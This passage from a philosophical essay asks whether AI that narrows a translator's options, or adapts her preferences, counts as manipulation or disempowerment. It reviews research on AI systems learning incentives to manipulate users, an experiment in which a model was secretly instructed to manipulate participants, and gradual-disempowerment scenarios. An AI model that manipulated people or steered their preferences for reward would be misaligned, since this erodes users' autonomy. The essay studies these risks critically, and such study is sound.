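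Schiller, Signorelli and Stamatiou (2025), in *The Intercepted Self*, discuss assistants that anticipate what a user wants and act on it. Today someone who wants to know when to leave for a meeting might check her calendar, search her email for the address and look at a map. An assistant could just tell her when to go. She would avoid many distractions, but she would also miss whatever she might have come across while looking. Schiller and colleagues quote Gabriel and colleagues' definition, on which a good assistant avoids surprising its user, though Gabriel and colleagues suggest that it could propose something new if it asked permission. Unless it does so, an assistant that never surprises her will seldom show her anything she didn't already expect to like.

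Sour grapes probably doesn't explain what happens next, because people can't be frustrated by an option they never see. They may just not develop a taste for it. They also may not object to a narrow menu, if it works like the unnoticed restrictions that Laurin and colleagues studied. But that experiment concerned policies, and Schiller and colleagues' argument is conceptual.

Every set of options leaves something out, and people are often grateful for this. Danaher and Sætra cite the legal scholar Cass Sunstein's view that people often need a rest from choosing more than they need practice at it. A bookshop leaves out most of the world's books, but its customers can go to another shop with a different selection. Someone who does everything through one assistant may see the same selection wherever she goes.

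### Institutions that stop needing people

Kulveit and colleagues, who include Nora Ammann, are mainly concerned that people could lose influence over the economy, culture and the state. They argue that these have served people fairly well partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because all three have depended on human labour. Governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials, so they have reason to educate people and listen to them. If AI did most of this work, governments would have less reason to do either. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to states funded by oil revenue, which depend less on taxing their citizens and tend to be less accountable to them.

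In the milder version of the scenario, elections continue and people may even be richer, but politicians rely on AI to advise them and draft laws that few people can understand. People can still vote, strike and protest, but doing so achieves less. This could happen without any AI system disobeying anyone or seeking power, because companies and governments adopt AI to keep up with their competitors.

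People might then stop wanting a say. Kulveit and colleagues don't present evidence for this step, but Elster's account of resigned subjects suggests how it could happen. Such a change would also complicate the argument of *Gradual Disempowerment*, which defines a society's alignment as the degree to which it satisfies what people want. If people stopped caring about influence, a society could count as well aligned even if they had none. The paper's definition of disempowerment avoids this problem because it depends on whether people can command resources or affect outcomes, regardless of how they feel about it.

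This is mostly a forecast. Kulveit and colleagues cite figures that put labour's share of American national income at about 60% for over a century, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues found no general displacement of workers by mid-2026. *Why do we need social singularity* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that they depend on uninterrupted progress in AI. A slowdown would give institutions more time to adjust, but it wouldn't affect the argument that institutions treat people better when they need them.

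### When AI adds options

Danaher and Sætra think that technology usually gives people more options than it takes away, at least across society as a whole. Often one person loses an option because someone else has gained one. Cheap translation took away Ana's commissions, but it also lets people read books that no publisher would have paid her to translate. Kulveit and colleagues themselves expect AI to offer tutoring and therapy on a scale that human teachers and therapists could never match.

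These gains can change values too, and we often have less reason to distrust the result. A man who has always called philosophy a waste of time may do so because he can't follow it. If an AI tutor helps him understand one of Plato's dialogues and he loves it, he has now experienced both ignorance and understanding and can compare them. If he still dislikes it, his dislike is better founded than before. Elster defended early industrialisation on similar grounds, as a release from adaptive preferences.

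Having more options isn't always better, as Danaher and Sætra also note. The philosopher Ian Carter measures freedom by how many of the conceivable options a person has, so a new option that replaces an old one leaves her no freer. Joseph Raz thinks the quality of the options matters more than the number. On his view, a hundred more AI-written novels may matter less than one weekly Spanish group. New options can also be so tempting that they distort people's judgement, which was one of Dai's worries.

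A new option can also become an obligation. Danaher and Sætra cite research suggesting that washing machines and other household appliances let many women consider a career, and that people then began to expect them to have one. Other scholars say the machines mainly raised standards of cleanliness and kept women at home doing more laundry. If the first account is right, a woman who preferred her job to housework soon after getting a washing machine had a real choice between them, while her granddaughter may have the same preference because she has never met anyone who would respect her for staying at home.

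## What tests for manipulation find when there is no persuader

AI companies and regulators already check whether AI systems manipulate people. If those checks also detected changes like Ana's, nobody would need to design new ones. Her case involves two AI systems, the translation software that ended her commissions and the assistant that now finds her checking jobs, and one might pass a check that the other fails.

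### Who counts as a manipulator

Philosophers disagree about how much a manipulator has to intend. *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (2019), by Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum, sets a demanding standard. Manipulators must intend to influence someone's decision, hide what they are doing, and exploit weaknesses in how the person decides. A publisher who secretly fed Ana's doubts about her own prose would meet that standard. Her actual publishers had no plans for what she should want, and they didn't need to hide anything or exploit any weakness to stop sending her books.

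*Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) describes the philosopher Marcia Baron's view that people can manipulate without being aware of it, if they are pursuing an aim and are reckless about how they achieve it. On this view, a salesman who says whatever seems to work, and never wonders whether it is fair, would be manipulating his customers. But his aim is to influence someone, since he wants a customer to buy something. If any aim were enough, every company that carelessly pursued a profit would be manipulating everyone it affected.

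Michael Klenk made carelessness the core of his definition of manipulation in *(Online) manipulation* (2022). On his view, someone manipulates if he wants another person to do, think or feel something, and doesn't care whether his method shows her any reasons she has to do so. The manipulator may be open about it and mean no harm. This could apply to Ana's assistant if its developers built it to get her to accept suggestions and never considered whether its selection left out jobs she would have reason to want. It doesn't apply to the translation software, which isn't meant to get Ana to do anything.

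Ruth Faden and Tom Beauchamp came closest to Ana's situation in *A History and Theory of Informed Consent* (1986). They held that people can manipulate others by changing their options, as well as through information and psychological pressure. A doctor who wants patients to join a trial, for example, might make the ordinary treatment available only at a distant clinic. But Faden and Beauchamp were describing something people do on purpose to influence someone. If Ana's publishers had stopped commissioning translations in order to push her into checking, they would have manipulated her options. They stopped to save money, so on this account they did not manipulate her, even though she lost the same work.

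### Incentive, intent, covertness and harm

Carroll and colleagues asked how these ideas apply to AI systems that learn to manipulate people without their designers intending it. They described four features that a definition of manipulation might include and how researchers could measure each one, but they didn't choose a single definition.

An AI system has an incentive to influence people if doing so would increase its reward during training. Researchers can look for such incentives by drawing a diagram of causes and effects. Suppose a system chooses posts a₁ for a user in state s₁ and receives a reward r₁. The posts also change the user a little, so she is in state s₂ when the system chooses again and receives r₂. A system trained to maximise only r₁ gains nothing by changing her. But if it is trained to maximise the sum of its rewards, the diagram has a path from a₁ through s₂ to r₂,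 and the system can gain by making her easier to please.

The two systems in Ana's case have different diagrams. The translation software was rewarded in training for translating well. Its translations later affected Ana through the publishers, but its diagram has no path from what she wants back to that reward. The assistant's reward depends on how she rates its suggestions, and what it shows her this year may affect what she likes next year. If its training takes those later ratings into account, it has an incentive to keep her tastes narrow and easy to predict.

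Carroll and colleagues point out that an incentive to manipulate doesn't prove manipulation, since a system may never learn to act on it, and that a system without any incentive could still manipulate someone by chance. They also admit that the diagrams can be hard to draw, because it isn't obvious how to separate a person's beliefs from her preferences.

For intent, they look for signs that a system plans how its behaviour will affect some objective. Under one definition they discuss, by their co-author Ashton, a system intends a result if it could have acted differently, can observe when the result occurs, foresees that its action will cause it, and benefits from it. The translation software can't observe or foresee Ana's change of heart. The assistant might meet all four conditions, but researchers would have to find out what it predicts about her, and a model's predictions are often not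 accessible from outside.

Carroll and colleagues think a test for manipulation that leaves out intent is too broad. It would count a system as a manipulator if, while trying out actions at random, it once did something covert and harmful that happened to earn a reward. But intent is hard to include, because researchers don't agree on how to measure it.

Covertness is the degree to which a person is unaware of how a system is trying to change her. Researchers could ask people whether they are aware of this, but people may be wrong about how a system works, and the question itself may prompt them to say yes. Even the engineers may not know what their system has learned. A rougher measure is how well users understand the system. Ana understands hers poorly, since she doesn't know that her assistant passes over translation jobs. But most people understand very little about the AI systems they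 use, so by this measure almost all of those systems would be covert. Nobody has tried to conceal anything from Ana either, so Colburn's idea of a covert explanation fits her case better, because it doesn't require anyone to have hidden the explanation.

Harm is the only one of the four that doesn't depend on what the system is trying to do. It is usually judged by asking whether the person would have been better off if the system had not acted, which requires a baseline for how she would have changed anyway. Ana lost income, so she was harmed in at least one way. Whether her new preference is a further harm depends on what one thinks a good life requires, and Carroll and colleagues expect such judgements to be politically contentious. Harm alone doesn't show manipulation, since a flood that destroyed her office would also have harmed her.

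### An experiment with 10,101 people

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) tested whether the company's Gemini 3 Pro could manipulate people. Its nine studies covered public policy, investments and health supplements, with a total of 10,101 participants in the UK, the US and India.

Participants first gave their opinion, on a scale from 0 to 100, on a question such as whether the police should use facial recognition in public. A third of them then turned over cards with arguments that favoured one side. The rest discussed the question for at least five turns with the model, which had secret instructions to argue for one side. It also had instructions to use particular manipulative techniques with half of these participants and not to deceive the other half. Afterwards, participants gave their opinion again and had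 a chance to act on it, for instance by signing a petition or giving up part of their bonus.

Akbulut and colleagues measured the model's behaviour separately from its effects. They measured behaviour by having a language model search the policy conversations for eight cues, including appeals to fear and guilt, false urgency, false promises and pressure to conform. At least one cue appeared in 30.3% of the tested model's replies when it had instructions to manipulate and in 8.8% when it didn't.

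The effects were largest for investments. Among participants who weren't initially opposed to the fund that the model or the cards promoted, 49% moved at least halfway towards full support after talking to the model instructed to manipulate, compared with 42% for the model without those instructions and 17% for the cards. In the health studies, fewer participants moved that far with the model without those instructions (50%) than with the cards (58%).

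Manipulating more often did not reliably change more minds. Across three subjects and four measures of belief and behaviour, the two versions of the model differed significantly in only three of twelve comparisons. Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less change in belief, while disparaging other groups was associated with more. Counting manipulative cues is therefore a poor way to tell whether a conversation has changed someone, and it can't detect a change that didn't come from a conversation.

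The experiment also couldn't have detected an adaptive preference, because nobody lost an option: both funds and both supplements stayed available throughout. This follows from the definition Akbulut and colleagues chose. They treat manipulation as a kind of persuasion, and persuasion as influence aimed at changing what someone believes or does. They set aside coercion, which restricts people's choices, and nudging, which rearranges them. If they asked Ana how much she would like to translate novels before and after a chat with her assistant, she would probably give the same low number twice, because her preference changed years ago.

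Their list of cues could even count against an assistant that tried to help Ana. One cue is making someone doubt her own perception, which they define to include questioning her recollection of events. Suppose the assistant has access to Ana's old emails and asks whether she is sure she never cared for translating. Someone who applied the definition literally could mark this question as manipulative, but would find nothing to mark if the assistant simply agreed with her.

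### A million and a half conversations

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, studied ordinary use instead. They had language models classify 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant, Claude, from about a week in December 2025. They define a person as disempowered to the extent that her beliefs about reality are inaccurate, her value judgements are not authentically her own, or her actions don't fit her values. An interaction with AI is disempowering if it moves her in any of these directions. This definition, which doesn't mention intentions or techniques, sounds much more likely to cover Ana.

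A conversation seldom reveals what someone really values, so Sharma and colleagues mostly measured the potential for disempowerment. For example, if a user tells the AI that she trusts only its ethical guidance, the potential for distorted value judgements is severe, whether or not the guidance is good. Severe potential for distorted beliefs appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about 1 in 1,300. Severe potential for distorted value judgements and for distorted actions was rarer, but each appeared in more than 1 in 10,000 conversations. The risk was concentrated in personal matters. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential for some kind of disempowerment, compared with less than 1% of those on software development.

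They also looked for signs that people had actually become disempowered, such as regretting a message the AI had written or acting on a conspiracy theory it had confirmed. They found distorted beliefs in 0.048% of conversations, distorted actions in 0.018%, and no distorted value judgements.

The AI may still have distorted some users' values. The researchers saw only one conversation at a time, and they could detect a distorted value judgement only if the user recognised it and said so before the conversation ended. They compare the people they would miss to someone who gradually loses herself in a relationship and realises it years later. Ana hasn't realised that anything happened to her. Her high ratings of her assistant aren't reassuring either, because rated conversations with at least moderate potential for disempowerment got more approval than average.

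Better data alone wouldn't bring Ana's loss within the definition. Sharma and colleagues hold that people can be empowered in almost any situation, including prison, if they understand it and act on their own values. In their example, someone values lasting friendships but lives where distance or other people's priorities make them hard to keep. She isn't disempowered in their sense, even though the world doesn't match her values. Losing a skill doesn't count either, unless she needs it to see things accurately or to judge and act by her values. These exclusions make disempowerment measurable in conversations, but they also mean that nobody can be disempowered merely by losing options.

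Ana might still meet one of the conditions, because her belief that she never cared for translating may be false. If she told her assistant about this belief and it warmly agreed, a classifier might mark the reply as sycophantic, provided its input included some reason to doubt her. Sharma and colleagues give their best rating to an AI that helps people clarify their own values and offers several perspectives, so they would probably approve of an assistant that asked about the old emails. The Google DeepMind test could count the same question as a manipulative cue.

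### The European ban

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act depends less on intention than most definitions of manipulation do. It bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques "with the objective, or the effect" of materially distorting people's behaviour, if this causes or is likely to cause significant harm. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* explains that lawmakers added the word "effect" so that the ban would also cover distortions nobody intended. The ban took effect in February 2025. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act, shows that a July 2026 amendment did not change this wording but added bans on sexual images made without consent and on child abuse material.

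The *EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* confirm that a system can count as manipulative even if neither the company that makes it nor the one that uses it intends any manipulation. The system might learn manipulative techniques from its training data, or because they earn it better ratings from people. In one example, a company builds a chatbot to help people live healthily, but the chatbot exploits some users' weaknesses and gets them to exercise without rest or water. The company's good intentions are not a defense if someone is likely to have a heart attack as a result.

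The ban doesn't cover Ana's case, even though losing her commissions changed what she wants and does. The distortion must be the effect of a technique, and the Commission requires a plausible causal link between the two. The translation software used no technique on Ana. Because the ban includes the word "effect", regulators don't have to show that anyone aimed at a distortion, but they still have to identify something the system did to influence people.

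The Commission also excludes distortions that come from outside the AI system and that the company couldn't reasonably foresee or control, such as those caused by a user's private troubles. A company that sells translation software can easily foresee that translators will lose work, so this exclusion might not protect it. But the company doesn't need the exclusion, because its software isn't manipulative.

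Ana's assistant is a harder case. The Commission says that people need to know their options to make an informed decision, and Ana doesn't know about the openings for translators. It also lists misdirection, or drawing attention to some things to prevent people from noticing others, as a subliminal technique. But the assistant leaves out translation jobs because her record suggests that she wouldn't want them. The Commission describes personalised recommendations as lawful persuasion if the system is transparent and uses people's preferences and controls. If Ana can see and change her settings, the assistant is probably legal. If she can't, a regulator would still have to show that it used a manipulative technique and was likely to cause significant harm.

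A second ban covers systems that exploit people's vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. The Commission says such a situation could include temporary unemployment, so Ana might have been vulnerable in this sense soon after her commissions stopped. But the ban would apply only if the system also exploited her vulnerability. The Commission says software that disabled people can't use doesn't exploit their disabilities, because it doesn't target them. Similarly, software that leaves translators short of money doesn't exploit their poverty.

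Courts might read the law more broadly than this. Germany's network regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, notes in *Prohibited practices* that the guidelines are not binding. While the law was still a draft, *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) called for clearer definitions of its vague concepts. But the Commission argues for a narrow reading because companies that break the ban face the Act's highest fines, up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

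### What companies tell their models

AI companies also publish rules for how their models should behave. In one version of its *Model Spec* (2025), OpenAI promised not to let anyone use its models for manipulation or "for undermining human autonomy". If Colburn is right, the software may have reduced Ana's autonomy, but publishers were using it to translate books, not to reduce her autonomy.

OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* says the company wants its models to follow instructions from OpenAI, developers and users instead of pursuing the good of humanity on their own, because it values people's autonomy and doesn't want to decide moral questions for everyone. This policy would protect Ana from an assistant that decided it knew better than she did. But an assistant that followed the policy would also find her more checking jobs, because she asks for them.

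Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for its Claude models says Claude should not influence people by exploiting their psychological weaknesses or bypassing their reasoning. It adds that something has probably gone wrong if Claude is influencing someone in a way it wouldn't be comfortable disclosing. Ana's assistant would easily pass this test, since it could comfortably tell her that it suggests checking jobs because she likes them.

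Under the constitution, Claude should also consider people's long-term interests and avoid encouraging dependence that they wouldn't endorse on reflection. This covers more than manipulation, and an assistant following it carefully might mention a novel that needs a translator. But the rule doesn't help the assistant recognize that Ana's preference may have adapted, and if it asked her to reflect, she might well endorse what she has now. Neither company's rules address what happens to translators when publishers buy a model that translates well and behaves perfectly.

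### Ana's results

The table shows what each test would have to work with in Ana's case.

| Test | What it takes as input | What there is to find in Ana's case | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum | Someone's intentions and methods | Publishers who wanted to save money | No manipulation |
| Baron | An aim, and recklessness about the means | No aim of getting Ana to change | No manipulation |
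| Klenk | An aim, and whether the method shows people their reasons | An assistant that selects jobs by her past ratings | Software cleared; assistant possibly manipulative |
| Faden and Beauchamp | Deliberate changes to information, psychology or options | Lost options, but no attempt to influence her | No manipulation |
| Carroll and colleagues: incentive | A diagram of the system's training and rewards | No path for the software; perhaps one for the assistant | Software cleared; assistant depends on its training |
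| Carroll and colleagues: intent | Evidence of planning | No plan in the software; the assistant's predictions are unknown | Software cleared; assistant uncertain |
| Carroll and colleagues: covertness | What Ana knows about the system's influence | She doesn't know which jobs the assistant leaves out | Uncertain |
| Carroll and colleagues: harm | Her life compared with an alternative | Lost income and a disputed change of values | Some harm, which doesn't prove manipulation |
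| Akbulut and colleagues: cues | The model's messages | Lists of checking jobs | No manipulation |
| Akbulut and colleagues: effects | Opinions before and after a conversation | The same low opinion of translating | No effect |
| Sharma and colleagues | One conversation at a time | An ordinary search for work | No disempowerment |
| AI Act, manipulation | A technique, a distortion and significant harm | No technique in the software; filtering by the assistant | Software legal; assistant probably legal |
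| AI Act, vulnerability | Exploitation of a vulnerable person | Perhaps a vulnerable person, but no exploitation | Legal |
| OpenAI's and Anthropic's rules | A model's behaviour | Suggestions that follow her instructions | Probably within the rules |

Of these tests, the four philosophical definitions, the intent measure and the AI Act's ban on manipulation can't apply to the translation software, because they assess an attempt to influence someone and there wasn't one. No amount of evidence would change this, since reading every calculation inside the software would only make researchers more certain that there was no attempt to influence Ana.

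Other tests could in principle detect a change like Ana's, but they don't cover the period in which it happened. Sharma and colleagues looked for evidence of distorted values, which Ana may have, but only within single conversations. Her preference changed over several years in which she took the work she could get. Akbulut and colleagues compared people's opinions before and after an event, which is a good way to detect a change, but the event was always a conversation or a set of cards. To detect Ana's change, they would have had to give her the first questionnaire before her commissions stopped and the second some years later.

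Someone responsible for these systems should therefore interpret a clean result differently depending on the test. An audit that finds the translation software manipulated nobody is correct, but a study of conversations that finds no distorted values may have missed changes in people's values that happened elsewhere.

### Widening the definition

If the concept of manipulation is too narrow to cover Ana's case, we could widen it. Klenk's definition suggests we could do this by counting careless influence as manipulation, whether or not anyone intends or hides it. This would cover an assistant whose developers reward it for accepted suggestions and never check what it leaves out, the assistant that never shows Ana's niece a novel, and a social media feed that learns to make people angry because angry people keep scrolling. The developers could do something about each of these, for example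 by having the assistant occasionally show a job that doesn't match the user's record.

An assistant could reasonably leave out thousands of jobs that Ana would never want, just as every bookshop leaves out books. Its developers would be careless if they could foresee that its selection would narrow what people want and did nothing to find out. Carroll and colleagues suggest that "coercion" might be a better word for some of these cases. They think a search engine could be exercising coercive power if people depend on it for their options and it hides some of them to serve its own objectives. Ana's assistant also hides some of her options, but only because it is trying to give her what she likes.

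This wider definition still leaves out the translation software, because being careless about how one influences someone requires trying to influence her. It also leaves out people affected by an AI system's dealings with someone else, such as the Spanish group that closed when some of its members switched to an AI tutor, and people whose friends spend their evenings with AI companions.

We could include them by taking Faden and Beauchamp's idea that people can manipulate options and dropping the requirement that they do it on purpose, but this would also include many ordinary actions. Anyone who changed another person's options, and thereby what she wanted, would be a manipulator. Suppose Ana won a commission that another translator had hoped for, and he gave up on novels and came to prefer legal documents. By this definition, Ana manipulated him. The same would be true of someone who takes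 the last place on a course, opens a better restaurant across the street or retires from a choir that can't replace her, if another person's wants changed as a result. Ordinary markets constantly change people's options, and people often adjust what they want in response.

Requiring that the change be harmful would exclude some of these cases. But the other translator may have lost as much as Ana did. To say that her change was worse than his, we would need a standard for when an adapted preference is corrupted, such as Nussbaum's or Khader's. We could then apply that standard directly to Ana's preference, and calling the change manipulation would only add the false suggestion that someone manipulated her.

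The broadest proposed definitions of manipulation cover almost all influence. According to Carroll and colleagues, some researchers classify any intentional influence as manipulation, whether or not it does harm, and others classify any significant change in preferences that way. Under either definition, teaching would be manipulation. Carroll and colleagues give the example of an AI system that chooses the order of maths exercises so that students learn more, which would be useless if it didn't change what they believe. People can also agree to this kind of influence or ask for it, as when someone signs up for a course hoping to learn to enjoy poetry.

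The proposal to count all intentional influence as manipulation would include a good maths teacher but not the translation software that ended Ana's career, because the software influenced her without any intention. Counting every significant change in preferences would include the software, but a poetry teacher would then be judged more manipulative the more of his students came to love poetry.

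Still, one practical argument for a wide definition is that it would extend the rules the EU and the AI companies already have against manipulation, without anyone having to write new ones. This seems worth considering for careless assistants, because their developers could change how they select what people see. But a company that sells translation software could comply only by selling software that translates badly or by not selling any, and readers would lose the extra books they can now afford. If Ana should have had help when her commissions stopped, a government could have offered her retraining or income support without first showing that anyone manipulated her.

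## Whether it matters that nobody caused the change on purpose

If nobody manipulated Ana, perhaps there is less to object to. People usually resent losing a job more when a rival schemed to get them fired than when a recession caused it, and they might feel the same about losing an ambition. In work on free will, philosophers have examined whether this difference in attitude makes sense by comparing stories in which the same change happens to someone by design and by accident.

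### Sally, Natalie and Professor Plum

*On the manipulator-focused response to manipulation cases* (De Marco and Cyr, 2024) begins with two killers from the work of the philosopher Alfred Mele. When he was young, Chuck enjoyed torturing animals but had some qualms about it. He deliberately rid himself of those qualms, and now he kills a homeless man. Sally was one of the kindest people on Earth when she went to bed, but overnight a team of psychologists erased her values and gave her Chuck's. She wakes up wanting to kill her neighbour George. The desire surprises her, but on reflection she finds that it fits everything she now values, and she kills him that afternoon.

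Many people think that Chuck is responsible for his killing and Sally isn't responsible for hers, although their states of mind are much alike. A natural explanation is that the psychologists changed Sally on purpose. De Marco and Cyr add the case of Natalie, who was as sweet as Sally until a strange electromagnetic storm over her house changed her in the same way. If Natalie isn't responsible either, Sally's excuse can't depend on someone having planned the change.

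Derk Pereboom made a similar argument with four stories about a Professor Plum, which *In defence of the Four-Case Argument* (Matheson, 2015) sets out in full. In each, Plum kills Ms White for selfish reasons. In one story, neuroscientists press buttons to make him reason selfishly. In another, they programmed him that way when they created him, and in a third, his family and community trained him to be selfish when he was too young to resist. In the last, Plum is an ordinary man in a world where earlier causes determine everything. Pereboom sees no relevant difference between the stories, so he concludes that if Plum isn't responsible when neuroscientists press the buttons, nobody is responsible in a world like the last one.

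An opponent can reply that other people shaped Plum in three of the stories but not in the last. Pereboom responds by replacing the neuroscientists with a machine that came into being spontaneously, without a designer. He thinks Plum would be no more responsible under the machine's control than under the neuroscientists'. He also thinks the only reason to insist that deliberate manipulation alone excuses people would be to save a theory.

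If a storm can damage a person's control over her values as badly as a team of psychologists can, then we can't conclude that Ana's autonomy is intact just because nobody schemed to change her values. We can accept this without accepting Pereboom's conclusion about ordinary people.

### How much bypassing it takes

Mele and others explain these cases by saying that the change bypassed the person's ability to assess her values and to keep or revise them. The storm bypassed Natalie's ability as thoroughly as the psychologists bypassed Sally's.

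It is less clear that losing her commissions excuses Ana. De Marco (2022), in *Manipulation, machine induction, and bypassing*, quotes a condition from Mele that excuses a person only in extreme cases. The person's values must for years have ruled out even wanting to do what she did, and she must have been responsible for those values. Something must then have bypassed her control without her consent and suddenly and radically changed them. The change must also have left her unable to act otherwise, or able to do so only because of other values it gave her. Ana's change took years, and her old values did not rule out wanting a job checking translations.

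In a much milder case of Mele's, Carl has promised himself not to snack for six months. Once a day, a manipulator uses subliminal messages to give him an urge to snack, which he can resist, and he gives in about 5% of the time. Mele finds it implausible that Carl's responsibility depends on whether his urges come from the messages or arise in the normal way. As De Marco points out, many everyday influences probably bypass our control too, so bypassing alone can't excuse us.

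Ana is somewhere between Carl and Natalie. If she is like the fox, she noticed none of her small losses of enthusiasm, and might have resisted any one of them if she had. But Carl still wants to keep his promise, whereas Ana no longer wants her old career. These conditions were also meant for judging blame, and Ana has done nothing that calls for an excuse. The only question in her case is whether she had a say in what she came to value. Many small changes that she never examined could leave her with as little say as one large change.

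### What a manipulator adds

Other philosophers think the manipulator matters. William Lycan wrote that in such cases we object to the victim being "the puppet of another person". Marcela Herdova, whose view De Marco and Cyr discuss, argues that being someone's tool can reduce a person's freedom or take it away.

The best support for this approach comes from another of Mele's stories, in which a goddess called Diana creates a zygote, knowing that it will grow into a man, Ernie, who will do a particular thing thirty years later. Bernie is exactly like Ernie, except that his parents conceived him in the ordinary way. Many people think Ernie is less responsible than Bernie for what he does. Bypassing can't explain this judgment, because Ernie had no earlier values to bypass.

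Ana's niece had no earlier ambitions either, but she is more like Bernie. She grew up after the commissions had gone, and nobody arranged her childhood to make her want to check machine output. Neither bypassing nor a manipulator's control gives us a reason to think she lacks autonomy.

Gideon Yaffe explains what manipulators do in more practical terms. He imagines a jailer who raises a prisoner in a dark room to make him docile, and compares the prisoner with a man confined in the same way by misfortune. If the prisoner becomes less docile, the jailer will correct him. No one would stop the unlucky man from changing, so more lives are open to him.

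This would distinguish Ana from the victim of a scheming publisher. If she regained her interest in translating, the schemer might feed her new doubts about her prose, but the job market wouldn't respond. Her assistant would help her by showing her more translation jobs if she began to look at them. But Yaffe also allows that something could keep a person on course without intending to. An assistant that treated every new interest as noise and kept steering her back to her old tastes might restrict her much as the jailer restricts his prisoner.

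De Marco and Cyr doubt that this covers all the cases. Sally would seem no more responsible for killing George if the psychologists died immediately after changing her, or if they had gone to the wrong address and changed her by mistake. In another example, Mac is transporting a machine that can alter people's values. A coffee cup falls on its button just as a bus passes, and the signal hits Claudia, a passenger on the bus. In one version she is a stranger, while in another Mac was already on his way to alter her values. It would be odd if she had less control over her new values in the second version just because of a plan Mac never carried out.

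A manipulator seems to add a wrong rather than do more damage to autonomy. Sally and Natalie have lost the same thing, but only Sally can accuse anyone of using her, namely the psychologists.

### How people judge such cases

Psychologists have tested whether our judgment of someone depends on the intentions of those who influenced them. For *Manipulating morality*, Phillips and Shaw had 78 people read about industrial workers who raided a village for food during a shortage and killed innocent people. In one version, the government had caused the shortage so that the workers would attack. In the other, it had destroyed the food stores by accident. The workers knew nothing about this, so their situation was the same in both versions. Yet on a seven-point scale, participants blamed the workers less when the government had planned the attack (4.35) than when it hadn't (5.32).

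A second study, with 334 people, kept the government's plan the same and changed only which village the workers attacked. Participants blamed the workers slightly less for attacking the village the government had in mind (3.89) than for attacking another one (4.27). They blamed the government equally in both versions, so they weren't just shifting blame from the workers to the government.

Phillips and Shaw then asked 300 people what had caused the act in four different stories. When someone had planned it, participants agreed more strongly that the planner *made* the others do it (5.27 versus 3.51). But they thought the situation had contributed just as much either way. They seem to have felt that a planner controls people from a distance, even when his plan doesn't change the pressure on them.

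Murray and Lombrozo (2016), in *Effects of Manipulation on Attributions of Causation, Free Will, and Moral Responsibility*, ran seven experiments with 480 people each to find out which features of manipulation matter. In one story, a businessman at a café deliberately jumps up and knocks over a table to kill the man sitting across from him. In one version, a tourist has dropped a pill into the businessman's coffee from the top of a skyscraper, and the drug makes him desperate to kill. In the other, a pigeon has dropped a nut into the coffee, and the businessman would rather kill someone than get scalded. Across all the stories, ratings of how freely the killer had acted averaged 2.64 with a manipulator and 5.62 without one.

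As De Marco and Cyr object, this comparison changes two things at once. The tourist is a manipulator and the pigeon isn't, but the drug also gives the businessman a new desire, whereas the nut only gives a ruthless man an occasion to act. Murray and Lombrozo's later experiments separate these differences to some extent. They combined ratings of freedom, blame, causation and moral responsibility into one score for the killer:

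| What changed between versions | Killer's score without it | Killer's score with it |
|---|---|---|
| The first person foresaw what the killer would do | 3.92 | 4.13 (not a significant difference) |
| The first person also intended it | 4.93 | 4.53 |
| The first person, who wanted the death, used a drug or similar means to create the desire to kill | 5.42 | 3.63 |

Bypassing the killer's reasoning therefore mattered much more than intending the killing. Even the small effect of intention may not reflect judgments about control. Murray and Lombrozo found that the businessman's intentions also affected how much responsibility people assigned to the tourist, although the businessman couldn't have influenced something the tourist had already done. People may just divide responsibility among everyone who wants the same result.

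None of the seven experiments had the pill fall into the coffee by accident, which would have been the closest match for Sally and Natalie. Murray and Lombrozo cite a closer match, a 2013 study by Adam Feltz in which people excused a man less when a brain tumour had influenced him than when another person had. So people seem to think it matters whether there is a schemer, even when both causes work inside the victim's head.

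We might expect people who hear about Ana to be less troubled than if a publisher had plotted against her, though these participants were judging sudden acts of violence, not a gradual change in what someone values. The two-village results also give us reason not to trust such reactions too far, because a plan the workers had never heard of can hardly have affected how freely they chose which village to attack.

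### Closed doors

So far the question has been whether Ana's new preference is her own. Political philosophers more often ask whether she is free to do what she no longer wants to do.

In his 1958 lecture *Two Concepts of Liberty*, Isaiah Berlin described freedom as the absence of obstacles to what a person wants. He rejected this definition in his introduction to *Four Essays on Liberty* (1969) because it implies that a master could free his slaves by conditioning them to want only what he allows. It also implies that a slave could free himself by giving up every desire his master might frustrate. Berlin admired the Stoics who recommended something like this, but he thought it was a sublime form of sour grapes. He therefore compared options to open doors, which add to a person's freedom whether or not she wants to go through them.

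By this standard, Ana did not become freer when she stopped wanting to translate. Publishers still offer her hardly any commissions, and asking whether she minds won't show how many options she has lost.

Berlin counted a closed door as a loss of political freedom only if other people had played some part in closing it, directly or indirectly, whether or not they meant to. Being unable to jump ten feet into the air, for example, doesn't make anyone politically unfree. The political philosopher David Miller developed this idea in *Constraints on Freedom* (1983), arguing that an obstacle limits someone's freedom only if another person is morally responsible for it.

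Miller imagines a person trapped in a room. If the wind blew the door shut, she can't leave, but nobody has made her unfree. If a colleague locked her in on purpose, he has made her unfree. So has a caretaker who closed the door without looking, if it was his job to check, because Miller thinks negligence can be enough. He was disagreeing with the economist Friedrich Hayek, who thought that the ordinary workings of a market don't make anyone unfree because nobody designs their results. Being responsible for someone's unfreedom doesn't mean being in the wrong, since a judge who rightly sends a murderer to prison still takes away his freedom.

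On Miller's view, Ana's freedom depends on what publishers owed her. If they had broken a contract, they would have limited her freedom, even if they only wanted to save money. But if they were free to buy translations wherever they liked, they may have only declined to help her, not obstructed her. Then she has fewer options but isn't less free in Miller's sense. Berlin's doors better measure what she has lost, while Miller's test is better for deciding who should have to justify the loss.

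### Preferences that injustice has shaped

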